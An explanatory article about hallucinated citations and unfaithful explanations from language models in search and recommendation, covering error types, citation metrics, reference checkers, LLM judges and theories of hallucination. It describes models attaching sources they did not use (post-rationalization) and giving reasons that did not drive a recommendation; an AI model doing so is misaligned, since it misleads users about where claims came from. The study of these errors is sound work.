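# Hallucinated Citations and Illogical Explanations from Language Models in Search and Recommendation

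## Kinds of citation and explanation error

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained to predict text. Companies use LLMs in search engines to write answers with links to sources, and in shopping, film and travel services to suggest items and give reasons for the suggestions. Both the sources and the reasons can be wrong. The word "hallucination", which people often use for all of these errors, is too broad to be useful for counting them. For example, a link to a page that never existed and a link to a real page on another subject are different errors, and finding them takes different checks.

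### How the systems produce answers

The simplest case is a model that answers without consulting any documents. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a huge body of text. The model then writes an answer one token at a time, following what the parameters make likely. Researchers call the factual content held in the parameters the model's parametric memory. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) traces invented content partly to the goal of predicting the next token, which favours fluent and plausible text over accurate text. References are easy for a model to invent because, as *GhostCite* (2026) points out, they follow rigid templates, which a model can imitate even when the cited work does not exist.

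An AI search engine answers a query in prose written by a model, usually with links to web pages. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model is given retrieved passages and answers from them. Google describes this process for its two generated-answer features, AI Overviews and AI Mode, in a guide for website owners. The ranking systems fetch pages from the search index, the system reviews them, and the answer appears with links to pages that support it. The model also generates related searches. For example, a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds may lead to searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

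A model that retrieves pages can still draw on its own memory. A researcher who studied four early products of this kind told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that it was unclear how often the models relied on the retrieved material and how often they departed from it and generated their own content.

A deep research agent searches and reads in many steps, then writes a long report with citations. When OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced one such agent, it gave the working time as 5 to 30 minutes, and *AgentIR* (2026) notes that these agents often run more than twenty rounds of retrieval on one task. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the process to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets. A fetch returns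 the content of one page. After each result the agent chooses its next action in light of everything it has done and seen so far. When it stops, it has a pool of evidence D, and it writes a report

r = f_θ(q, D)

where q is the user's request and θ stands for the model's parameters. The θ is where memory gets back in. Yu and colleagues describe agents that lack evidence for some part of a report and fill the gap from memory, often because the report's required structure calls for something there. They also describe agents that never open a page and work from the snippets alone.

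A recommender picks items for a user, such as products, films or restaurants. Traditional recommenders learn from records of what people clicked on, bought or rated. They rank items from a fixed catalogue, so they can rank items badly but cannot recommend an item outside it. In *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of adding a language model. The model can assist a traditional recommender, for instance by turning item descriptions into data for the ranking, or it can make the recommendations itself. In the second case, it receives the user's history and wishes as text and generates suggestions, with or without a list of candidates.

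Two invented examples help distinguish the errors. In the first, a parent asks an AI search engine whether a ten-month-old can have honey. It answers, "No. Babies under twelve months should not eat honey, because it can cause infant botulism," and cites a source. The advice is correct, and most of the variations below change only the source. In the second, Marta, who watches slow family dramas and has told her streaming service that she hates horror, asks it for a film. It suggests *The Winter Ferry* "because you like quiet stories about families".

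### Errors in citations

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. Suppose the honey answer cites a 2019 paper by "Harland and Osei" in a journal of child nutrition, but nobody ever wrote such a paper. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) describes a real case, in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was asked for recent papers on a marketing technique that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned a 2010 article with four authors, a volume, an issue and page numbers. The journal was real and the title and author names imitated genuine studies, but the article did not exist. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found similar combinations in other fabricated references: plausible venues paired with titles they never published, surnames from the right field in combinations that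 match no paper, and titles that almost paraphrase real ones. Since each part looks right by itself, a reader has to look up the complete reference to find out whether the work exists.

A corrupted reference is a citation to a real work with wrong details, such as authors, year or identifier. If the honey answer cites a real paper but gets the year wrong, a determined parent will still find it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the publication details of known papers. Sometimes a single field was wrong, and sometimes author, title and venue were all wrong. In the second case, the entry describes a different paper and is hard to distinguish from a fabricated one. Near-paraphrased titles are also hard to classify, since whether one counts as a garbled real paper or an invention depends on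 how close a match the study requires. Some differences are not errors, because one paper can have a preprint, a conference version and a journal version, each with its own correct entry.

A hallucinated URL is a cited web address that probably never existed, while a stale URL once worked but no longer does. Users see the same error page in both cases, so they have to search web archives to tell which is more likely.

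A citation is unsupported when its source is real but does not back the statement attached to it. For example, the citation for the honey warning might lead to a children's hospital page that discusses the sugar in honey but never mentions botulism. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort the ways a citation can be unsupported into nine categories, and the honey warning can illustrate most of them. In the examples that follow, the hospital page instead warns against honey for babies under twelve months.

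- An answer that put the limit at eighteen months would contain a numeric error.
- An answer that called honey safe for babies would reverse the source.
- An answer about maple syrup would have the wrong entity.
- "Young children should not eat honey" over-generalizes, while "babies should not eat raw honey" makes a general warning too narrow.
- If the answer added that corn syrup is dangerous too, and the page did not mention corn syrup, the source would support only part of the statement.

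The remaining categories are no evidence (the sugar page), odd substitutes for standard terms, and a catch-all. Liu and colleagues built their dataset largely from citations that people had distorted on purpose, so it does not show how often models make each error. However, they found a published example of every category except the catch-all.

*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, evaluates separately whether a report describes a legal authority accurately and whether that authority supports the report's claim. A report can summarize a rule correctly but use it to support a stronger claim than the rule allows, an error that a reader who checks only the summary would miss.

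A page can exist and contain the exact warning, yet still be a poor thing to cite. If the link goes to a recipe blog whose author mentions in passing that babies should not have honey, a checker who only compared the sentence with the page would pass it. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Verified Misguidance*. A personal blog may be adequate for an everyday cooking question but not for a medical one, so suitability depends on the question as well as the source. They also compare the purpose of the page with the purpose of the query. By that test, a honey seller's promotional page is a bad match for a factual question even if everything on it is true. They score agreement with the page's content separately. In their data, citations failed all three tests at once about as often as chance would predict, which is a good reason not to combine the tests.

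The hardest thing to establish is whether the model used the source. Suppose the link goes to a national health agency's page that carries the warning word for word. The model may have taken the warning from that page, or it may have produced the warning from parametric memory, which very likely contains advice this common, and attached the page because it matched. The parent sees the same sentence and link either way. In the second case the citation is unfaithful, meaning that the model did not use the source in producing the statement. Settling on an answer first and attaching a plausible source afterwards is called post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) note in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that a RAG system can give the right answer and cite a source it did not use.

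Company descriptions do not settle whether a system finds its sources before or after it writes the answer. Google writes that AI Overviews identify results from its index "to support the information presented in the overview", which is consistent with either order. Some systems are designed to attach sources afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the model writes the answer and a later step searches for evidence.

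Wallat and colleagues give the example of a system that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and retrieves two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. A model that already has the answer in memory may answer correctly and cite the document about the capital, which supports the answer but played no part in producing it. It may also give the correct answer but cite the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" occurs there.

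Their formal definition is stricter than the everyday sense of "used". A citation is faithful only if the document is among those the system retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Under that definition every unsupported citation is also unfaithful. It is cleaner to keep the two apart and to call a citation unfaithful whenever the model did not use the source, whether or not the source supports the statement. The opposite combination is then possible as well. A model might read a page about botulism from home-canned food, go on from there to honey, and cite the canning page, which it used and which does not support the warning. (The vocabulary in this field is a nuisance. "Fidelity", for Seo and colleagues and for Li and colleagues, means agreement with the source's content and has nothing to do with whether the model used it.)

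If the health agency's page supports the warning, the parent loses little in this case, since one click confirms the advice. But Wallat and colleagues argue that a citation is also a statement of where a claim came from, and that a false one earns undeserved trust, especially in law and medicine, where documents are hard to check. A more practical worry is that a model that answers from memory and then looks for a matching page will presumably do the same when its memory is out of date, and may then cite a page that only loosely matches.

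These tests don't establish whether the answer is true. The honey advice was correct whether it cited a fabricated paper, a page about sugar or a recipe blog. But if a real page wrongly gives the limit as six months and the answer repeats it, the page supports the answer and the advice is dangerous. The tests also apply only to citations the answer includes. Wallat and colleagues point to answers that attach several sources to incidental words and none to the fact the user asked for.

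### Errors in recommendations

*The Winter Ferry* may not exist. *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "PalmSky Beach Resort" that a model might propose even though it is not in the database. This is called an out-of-catalogue item, meaning one outside the set the recommender should draw on. The term also covers real films that the service does not carry. An invented film is the worse error, because Marta could perhaps rent a real one elsewhere.

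Suppose instead that the service has the film, but the model recommends it as a quiet story about a family when it is a loud heist thriller. The explanation is then false. Models are prone to this error when they have little information. *RDRec* (2024) used a model to extract the reasons behind customers' reviews. Given a very short review, the model added "engaging storylines", "immersive sound effects" and "smooth gameplay" without grounds.

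An explanation can also be true of the item but not fit what the user is known to like. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) calls this a preference-inconsistent explanation. Perhaps *The Winter Ferry* is a family drama after all, with a famous storm sequence, and the service recommends it to Marta for the storm, but nothing in her history suggests that she cares about spectacle. The film may still be a good choice for her.

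Marta's original reason passes all of these tests if the film is real and is a quiet family story, but it may still have had nothing to do with the choice. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models favour items near the start of a candidate list, so the film may have come up because of its position. An explanation is unfaithful when the stated reason does not match what drove the model's choice. The risk is obvious when an older ranking system picks the film and a model writes the reason afterwards without any information about the ranking.

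*RDRec* reports a case in which the system recommended the right product but gave an explanation that did not match the customer's review. The system's explanation was "Absolutely great product", while the customer had written "I wouldn't recommend this for painting your full nail." The study suggests that the system had learned to prioritize predicting users' choices over the reasons for them. That is plausible, but the mismatch is only indirect evidence because it doesn't show what drove the system's choice.

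Some reasons contradict the recommendation itself. "You asked for no horror, so here is a classic ghost story" is wrong regardless of the film's quality or Marta's other tastes. Deldjoo and colleagues warn of such lapses in longer conversations, where a model may later recommend a horror film to a user who hates them. They add that a model's written reasoning can contain errors and still lead to a reasonable pick, so a good suggestion doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound.

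"Illogical explanation" commonly refers to these contradictions, to reasons that do not fit the user, and to reasons that did not drive the choice. A reason that is only factually wrong about the item is a different kind of error. For example, "It is a quiet family story" would be a logical reason to recommend the heist thriller to Marta, but it misdescribes the film.

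## How the errors are counted

### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined both for AI search in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Suppose the parent who asked about honey gets a longer answer, with four sentences and five citations, A to E:

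| Sentence | Citations |
|---|---|
| 1. Babies under twelve months should not eat honey. | A gives the same warning. |
| 2. Honey can carry spores that cause infant botulism, and the illness weakens the muscles. | B covers only the spores, and C only the muscles. |
| 3. Early signs are constipation and a weak cry. | D mentions only constipation. E is about teething. |
| 4. Honey is generally safe after the first birthday. | None, although page A also says this. |

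A fully supports sentence 1, and B and C together fully support sentence 2. No cited page mentions the weak cry in sentence 3, and sentence 4 has no citation. Citation recall is therefore 2 out of 4, or 50%.

For precision, Liu, Zhang and Liang count a page that supports only part of a sentence if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. B and C count under this rule, along with A. D does not, because no cited page supports the claim about the weak cry, and E supports nothing. Citation precision is therefore 3 out of 5, or 60%.

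Neither recall nor precision is very informative alone, because an engine can score well on one and badly on the other. An engine could raise its recall by attaching every page it found to every sentence, but this would greatly lower its precision. It could also cite only page A, which would give it 100% precision but 25% recall.

The scores also depend on how a study divides an answer into claims and which claims it counts. If a study splits sentences 2 and 3 into two claims each, recall rises to 4 out of 6, or 67%, for the same answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang graded whole sentences and counted every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". A study that left out common knowledge would probably report higher recall.

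The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, scores RAG answers differently. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), graders checked only each sentence's first citation and gave half a point for partial support. Under these rules, the honey answer would score 67% on precision and 50% on recall. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) instead counts a statement as supported if at least one source anywhere in the response supports it. By that rule, sentence 4 passes because page A supports it, and sentence 2 fails because no single page covers both halves. The score is again 50%, but for a different pair of sentences.

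### Checking that a reference exists

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) describes the basic procedure, in which a checker looks up the reference's DOI (a permanent identifier for a published work), link and title in an index such as Crossref or Google Scholar. If the work exists, the checker then compares the authors, year, venue and page numbers with the index record. The lookup is meant to catch fabricated references, and the comparison is meant to catch corrupted ones. A DOI that doesn't lead to a page does not prove fabrication, since the work may be real and the DOI mistyped. *MagTrace* (2026) therefore records separately whether the DOI leads to a page and whether the work exists.

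Titles rarely match letter for letter, so a program needs a similarity threshold. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, scored similarity by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other. Scores of 85% or more counted as a match, and scores from 50% to 85% counted as a partial match. *MagTrace* left out 41 of 589 citations because the closest title was too similar to reject but not similar enough to accept.

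İlter's paper corrects its own first version and shows how badly such a check can go wrong. Version 1, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. For the re-audit in November 2026, İlter read the reference lists from the papers' source files instead of from PDFs and found that only 13 of 9,012 checkable scholarly references (0.14%) were fabricated.

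The original program had flagged 939 citations, none of which were among the 13. The new check confirmed the cited work in 652 cases. Another 208 matched no reference and were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines. The original program had often joined a DOI to the web address printed after it and looked up the combined string.

Better software still raises some false alarms because the indexes have gaps. Workshop papers, theses and technical reports are often missing, and Crossref covers older work poorly. Authors also rename papers between versions. Some databases block automated queries, and a badly written program will record the refusal as "not found". After İlter's automatic checks, 326 references still needed a second search and a manual verdict. Of these, 189 were real works, some since retitled. Another 19 existed but were in none of the indexes he had searched,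 18 were real works with damaged entries, and 79 were blog posts, reports and similar material.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) met the same problem on a much larger scale in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, which covers 111 million references in papers from 2020 to 2025. Their first title search left 4.9% of references unmatched. Removing non-academic sources cut this to 2.33%, and repairing badly extracted titles cut it to 1.54%. They then searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some real works still go unmatched after that, so they count only the excess over the unmatched rate from before LLMs. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) instead counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches fail and the entry contains demonstrably false details.

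Fabricated references can also pass as real. The first check classed eight of İlter's 13 as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. Two had the correct preprint number of a real paper but an altered title and authors, so looking up the number would have seemed to confirm them. İlter found such cases by reading the entries. No second person checked the verdicts, so the count of 13 could be slightly off.

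In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checking tools on 104 references from three documents. They also checked each reference by hand. Of these, 33 had problems, ranging from wrong authors to works that could not be verified.

| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
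| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |

HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than problem ones, so its flags did not help identify the problem ones on this test. This may be partly because it is built for papers in one particular conference format. The other tools could still help an author willing to recheck a few dozen flags by hand, but they are much less useful for estimating how common fabrication is.

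### Rare errors and false alarms

A checker's sensitivity is the share of fabricated references that it flags, and its specificity is the share of real references that it doesn't flag. A checker with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be far better than those in the table. If 0.3% of references were fabricated, a set of 100,000 would contain 300 fabricated references, and this checker would flag 285 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 99,700 real references, or 997. Only 285 of the 1,282 flagged references, or about 22%, would be fabricated.

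The figure is low because real references outnumber fabricated ones by more than 300 to 1. At that ratio, even a small rate of false alarms produces far more false flags than correct ones. If RefChecker's rates in the small test above held for these 100,000 references, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

The raw count is misleading too. The imagined checker flags 1.28% of references, more than four times the true rate. Even if it caught every real error, the figure would only change to 1.30%. When errors are rare, the accuracy of the count depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about rare violations of content rules.

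If a study knows its checker's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the count. The observed rate is a mixture of hits and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to models used as graders:

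true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the hypothetical checker, this gives (0.0128 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0028 / 0.94, or about 0.3%, which is correct.

Researchers can only estimate the specificity. If they put it at 98.5% instead of 99%, the same formula would return about −0.2%. Ten false alarms among 1,000 known real references give an estimate of 99%, but the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, a range several times wider than the 0.3% under study. When *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected four error rates for recommended films, three fell below zero.

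*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. When the observed rate of similar pairs is below 3.2%, the study sets its estimate to zero. A true rate of 1% would be very hard to detect with such a grader.

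The formula also gives unstable results when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this problem, and HalRef's figures above add up to 0.98. The formula also assumes that the error rates from the validation sample apply to the whole collection, which needs to be checked. A checker validated on recent computer science papers will probably raise more false alarms on a history bibliography full of old books.

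### Counting per citation or per answer

Studies can report very different error rates for the same system, depending on whether they count bad citations or answers with at least one bad citation. If 3% of citations are bad, the errors are independent, and each answer has 30 citations, the chance that all 30 are sound is 0.97^30, or about 40%. About 60% of answers then contain at least one bad citation. With 5 citations per answer the figure is 14%, and with 100 it is 95%.

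Errors tend to cluster because those in one answer often share a cause. If a search finds nothing useful, every sentence that depends on it may be wrong. An author who pastes one model-written reference without checking it has probably not checked the others. Stanford HAI reports that in the 2024 medical study, 30% of statements from GPT-4 with retrieval were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. If every response had five statements and the errors were independent, 83% of responses would have had at least one unsupported statement.

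When errors cluster, fewer answers contain one than a calculation assuming independent errors predicts, but those answers contain more errors on average. If 100 answers have 30 citations each and 90 of the citations are bad, scattering the bad ones at random would affect about 60 answers. At the other extreme, all 90 could fall in just three answers, and the per-citation error rate would still be 3%.

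A few papers can contain most of the fabricated references even if fabrications are a small share of each paper's references. Eleven of İlter's 13 fabrications were in two papers, and 46 of the 50 papers had none. Zhao and colleagues reject the idea that a few heavily contaminated papers explain the rise in unmatched references. On the preprint server arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% unmatched references grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more grew by only 0.1. İlter's result is compatible with this because even the worst paper had only 7 fabrications among 336 references, or 2%, and would count as lightly affected. Those 7 fabrications are still well above the roughly 0.5 expected by chance.

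Clustering also makes estimates less certain than they look. A standard approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of citations per answer and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same answer. With 30 citations per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.9, so 3,000 citations give about as much precision as 770 independent ones. The usual remedy is to resample whole papers or answers at random and see how much the result varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this 10,000 times with 82 papers. İlter's 95% interval, 0.08% to 0.25%, is probably too narrow because it treats each reference as independent. Without the two worst papers, the rate would be about 0.02%.

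### How well LLM judges agree with people

Checking whether a source supports a sentence requires reading both. Human graders are slow and expensive, so many studies use an LLM judge, a model that grades another model's output. They then check the judge's grades against human grades on a sample.

Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If 90% of citations are sound, two graders who each pass 90% of them at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

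kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports a judge with 86.7% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.50.

The largest comparison of human and model grades for support comes from the TREC 2024 track. Thakur and colleagues asked trained assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to grade answers from 45 submissions as fully, partially or not supported. For 22 topics, the assessors graded without seeing the grades from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model gave the same grade in 56% of 6,742 cases, and the published totals imply a kappa of about 0.33. For another 14 topics, the assessors could see GPT-4o's grade first, and agreement rose to 72% over 4,165 cases. At least some of that rise probably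 came from assessors deferring to the model, so 56% is the better estimate of agreement.

GPT-4o was also more lenient than the assessors. In the cases graded from scratch, it judged the citation unsupported in 18%, about half the assessors' 35%.

The assessors were sometimes wrong. An independent person regraded 537 of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. Some assessors had missed evidence in the middle of a passage, and some had apparently relied on what they already knew. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o more strongly than the independent person did, but models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. People also disagree with each other. When Liu, Zhang and Liang had three people grade each of 250 responses, pairwise agreement was just over 82%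 on the least consistent judgment.

LLM judges are better at ranking systems than at measuring error rates. In the 2024 track, GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the submissions similarly, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the open model GPT-OSS 120B with NIST assessors on 17 queries. The rankings were again close, but the model's scores were higher for nearly every submission. The top submission got a weighted precision of 0.84 from the assessors and 0.95 from the model, and another got 0.41 and 0.68.

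Several newer studies report much better agreement. Seo and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with the majority vote of three annotators on five citation judgments, using 200 samples for each, and kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.88. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compared a DeepSeek model with two people on 70 pairs of a clinical claim and a quotation. Kappa was 0.86 between the model and one person, 0.81 between the model and the other, and 0.85 between the two people. Short quotations are easier to grade than long passages, which may account for much of the improvement over TREC. In every disagreement, the DeepSeek model was stricter than the person, the opposite of the TREC pattern, so readers can't apply the same correction for leniency to all LLM judges.

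Many disagreements between graders are about the grading rule. Rao and Callison-Burch compared a judge's grades with a person's on 521 details of references and got a kappa of 0.67. Much of the disagreement was over whether a related publication type is partly right, and how to treat a preprint's DOI when the paper also has a published version. Without the publication type and DOI fields, kappa was 0.84.

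Good results on ordinary material may not carry over to harder cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.78 when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered them.

Model judges that agree well with people can still give very different error rates. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) used three models to grade the same 11,943 claims, each of which Gemini 2.5 Pro had attributed to a YouTube video. Gemini 3 Flash marked 3.8% to 6.0% of claims as unsupported, depending on the subject, and Grok 4.1 Fast marked 3.7% to 6.5%. GPT-5.2 marked 12.2% to 18.7%, mostly because it rejected claims that overstated what the video said. All three agreed with human annotators 80% to 95% of the time on 203 claims.

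The high share of supported claims explains much of this. Judged by one annotator's labels, GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected 5 of 55 supported claims, which barely lowers an agreement score. But if it wrongly rejected 9% of all supported claims, that alone would add more than eight percentage points to the measured error rate. Its true rate of wrongful rejection may be lower, because half of the sample came from claims that Gemini 3 Flash had rejected, and these are probably harder to grade. For the same reason, the sample's error rates cannot be used directly in the Rogan-Gladen formula, which requires rates that hold for the whole collection.

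## Why language models produce sources that do not exist

A model can produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. The best-known explanation is a mathematical theory that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2023 and that Kalai later extended with colleagues at OpenAI. As Kalai and Vempala acknowledge, the theory explains invented birthdays much better than invented references.

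### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) assumes ideal training text, which contains no errors and states at most one fact per document. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule connects them. For example, knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help predict the next person's.

The first step is to estimate how often new text will state a fact that the training text lacks. If we remove one statement from the training text at random, the remaining text lacks that fact only if the fact appeared only once. The share of statements that appear exactly once therefore estimates how often the next statement will be new. This is called the Good-Turing estimate. For example, if 20% of the statements about birthdays appear once, roughly 20% of future ones will be new to the model.

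The second step uses calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability turn up about that often, on average, in real text. A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has not seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. Roughly:

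hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration

The full bound subtracts two more terms. One depends on the ratio of facts to plausible falsehoods, and for birthdays it comes to 300/364, or 0.82, at 99% confidence, which makes the bound useless. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a version that works for birthdays and also allows for prompts and for answers of "I don't know":

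error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

Here E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. With 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, 20% of which appear once, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%, minus any miscalibration.

### From judging statements to generating them

The 2025 paper derives its results from a more general argument, which compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, and the task is to sort them. Any language model can take this test. If there are E possible errors, a statement counts as "judged valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

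generation error rate ≥ 2 × test error rate − V/E − miscalibration

where V is the number of valid statements.

The proof treats the two possible mistakes on the test separately. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. The statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the test error rate. If the model rejects a true statement, it gives that statement too little probability. But a calibrated model gives the low-probability statements as a group about as much probability as they have in real text, so if the true statements in that group get less than their share, the false ones must get roughly the difference.

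If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model with no other information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so rejecting it gives a test error rate of 50%. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate when it names a date is 364/365, also 99.7%.

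The link is useful because researchers already know a lot about why classifiers fail. They sometimes fail because the data contain no pattern, as with birthdays, and sometimes because the model represents a pattern badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Models process text as tokens, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and counts reliably. Models rarely misspell words because spelling has a pattern that they represent well.

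A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid all these errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text. If a model put too much or too little total probability on the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training on prediction tends to remove that kind of miscalibration. This applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text. Later training to make a model more helpful and accurate can reduce both its calibration and its errors.

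### References as a special case

References seem to fit the theory well. Their form is regular and easy to learn, but many of their details are arbitrary, such as page numbers, which can't be worked out from a title. Plausible references also far outnumber real ones. Earlier studies that Rao and Callison-Burch review found that when models cite real works, they get the title right most often and the DOI least often, and that all models are prone to errors in volume and page numbers.

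But the bound depends on how many facts appear only once, and Kalai and Vempala expect few references to appear only once. Authors want people to notice their work, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on a CV, an institution's website and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that models don't statistically have to invent titles, and suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, because the parameters have to store so much else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, also expect few references to appear only once, and attribute the invented titles to poor models. They note that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data.

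This is plausible, but it is a much weaker explanation than the bound. It gives no estimate of how many references a model will invent. The claim that few references appear only once is also based on how academics behave, and neither paper counts such references. The claim is more convincing for titles than for page ranges and DOIs, which CVs and talk announcements often leave out.

### Tests of the predictions

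Miao and Kearns (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025) tested the bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first used very simple models that predict each item in a film record (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) from the item before it. Each model trained on 10,000 records and generated 10,000. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. The 50% figure is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

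They then trained four language models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once. In one T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about those examples, so it produced uncertain statements less often. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition cut it by 8% to 10%. The experiments support the link between facts that appear only once and hallucination, but the models are tiny by current standards, and none of the facts were references.

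One would expect language models to cite famous works correctly and to garble or invent references to obscure ones. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* tested this in 2025 by asking GPT-4.1, without web search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Each of the 100 references scored 2 if it was completely correct, 1 if some details were wrong and 0 if the paper did not exist. References with more than 818 citations, the median, averaged 1.25, and the rest averaged 0.73.

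That comparison is partly circular, because an invented paper has no citations, so the 19 invented references presumably fell into the lower group automatically. A better test uses only the 81 references that matched real papers, where the logarithm of the citation count correlated strongly (r = 0.75) with how closely the generated reference resembled the real one. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 citations to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

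The study concludes that the model reproduces references almost word for word once a paper has about 1,000 citations. But the published averages imply that only 17 of the 100 references were completely correct, so at least 32 of the 49 in the more-cited group contained an error. The similarity score measures overall resemblance, so a wrong page number hardly changes it. In one example, the model gave the right first author, year and title for a 2022 paper called "Mega" but invented co-authors, a conference and page numbers.

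The study is good evidence that prominence helps a model recall details, but weaker evidence that obscurity leads to invention, because an invented reference does not correspond to any particular obscure paper. Testing that would require asking the model for each paper on a list of real ones, both famous and obscure. Recent papers also tend to have fewer citations and to appear less in training text, so age may account for part of the correlation. The result also doesn't show why references go wrong, since models should recall prominent works better whether the cause is too few mentions in the training text or too little capacity to store them.

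### Why models guess instead of abstaining

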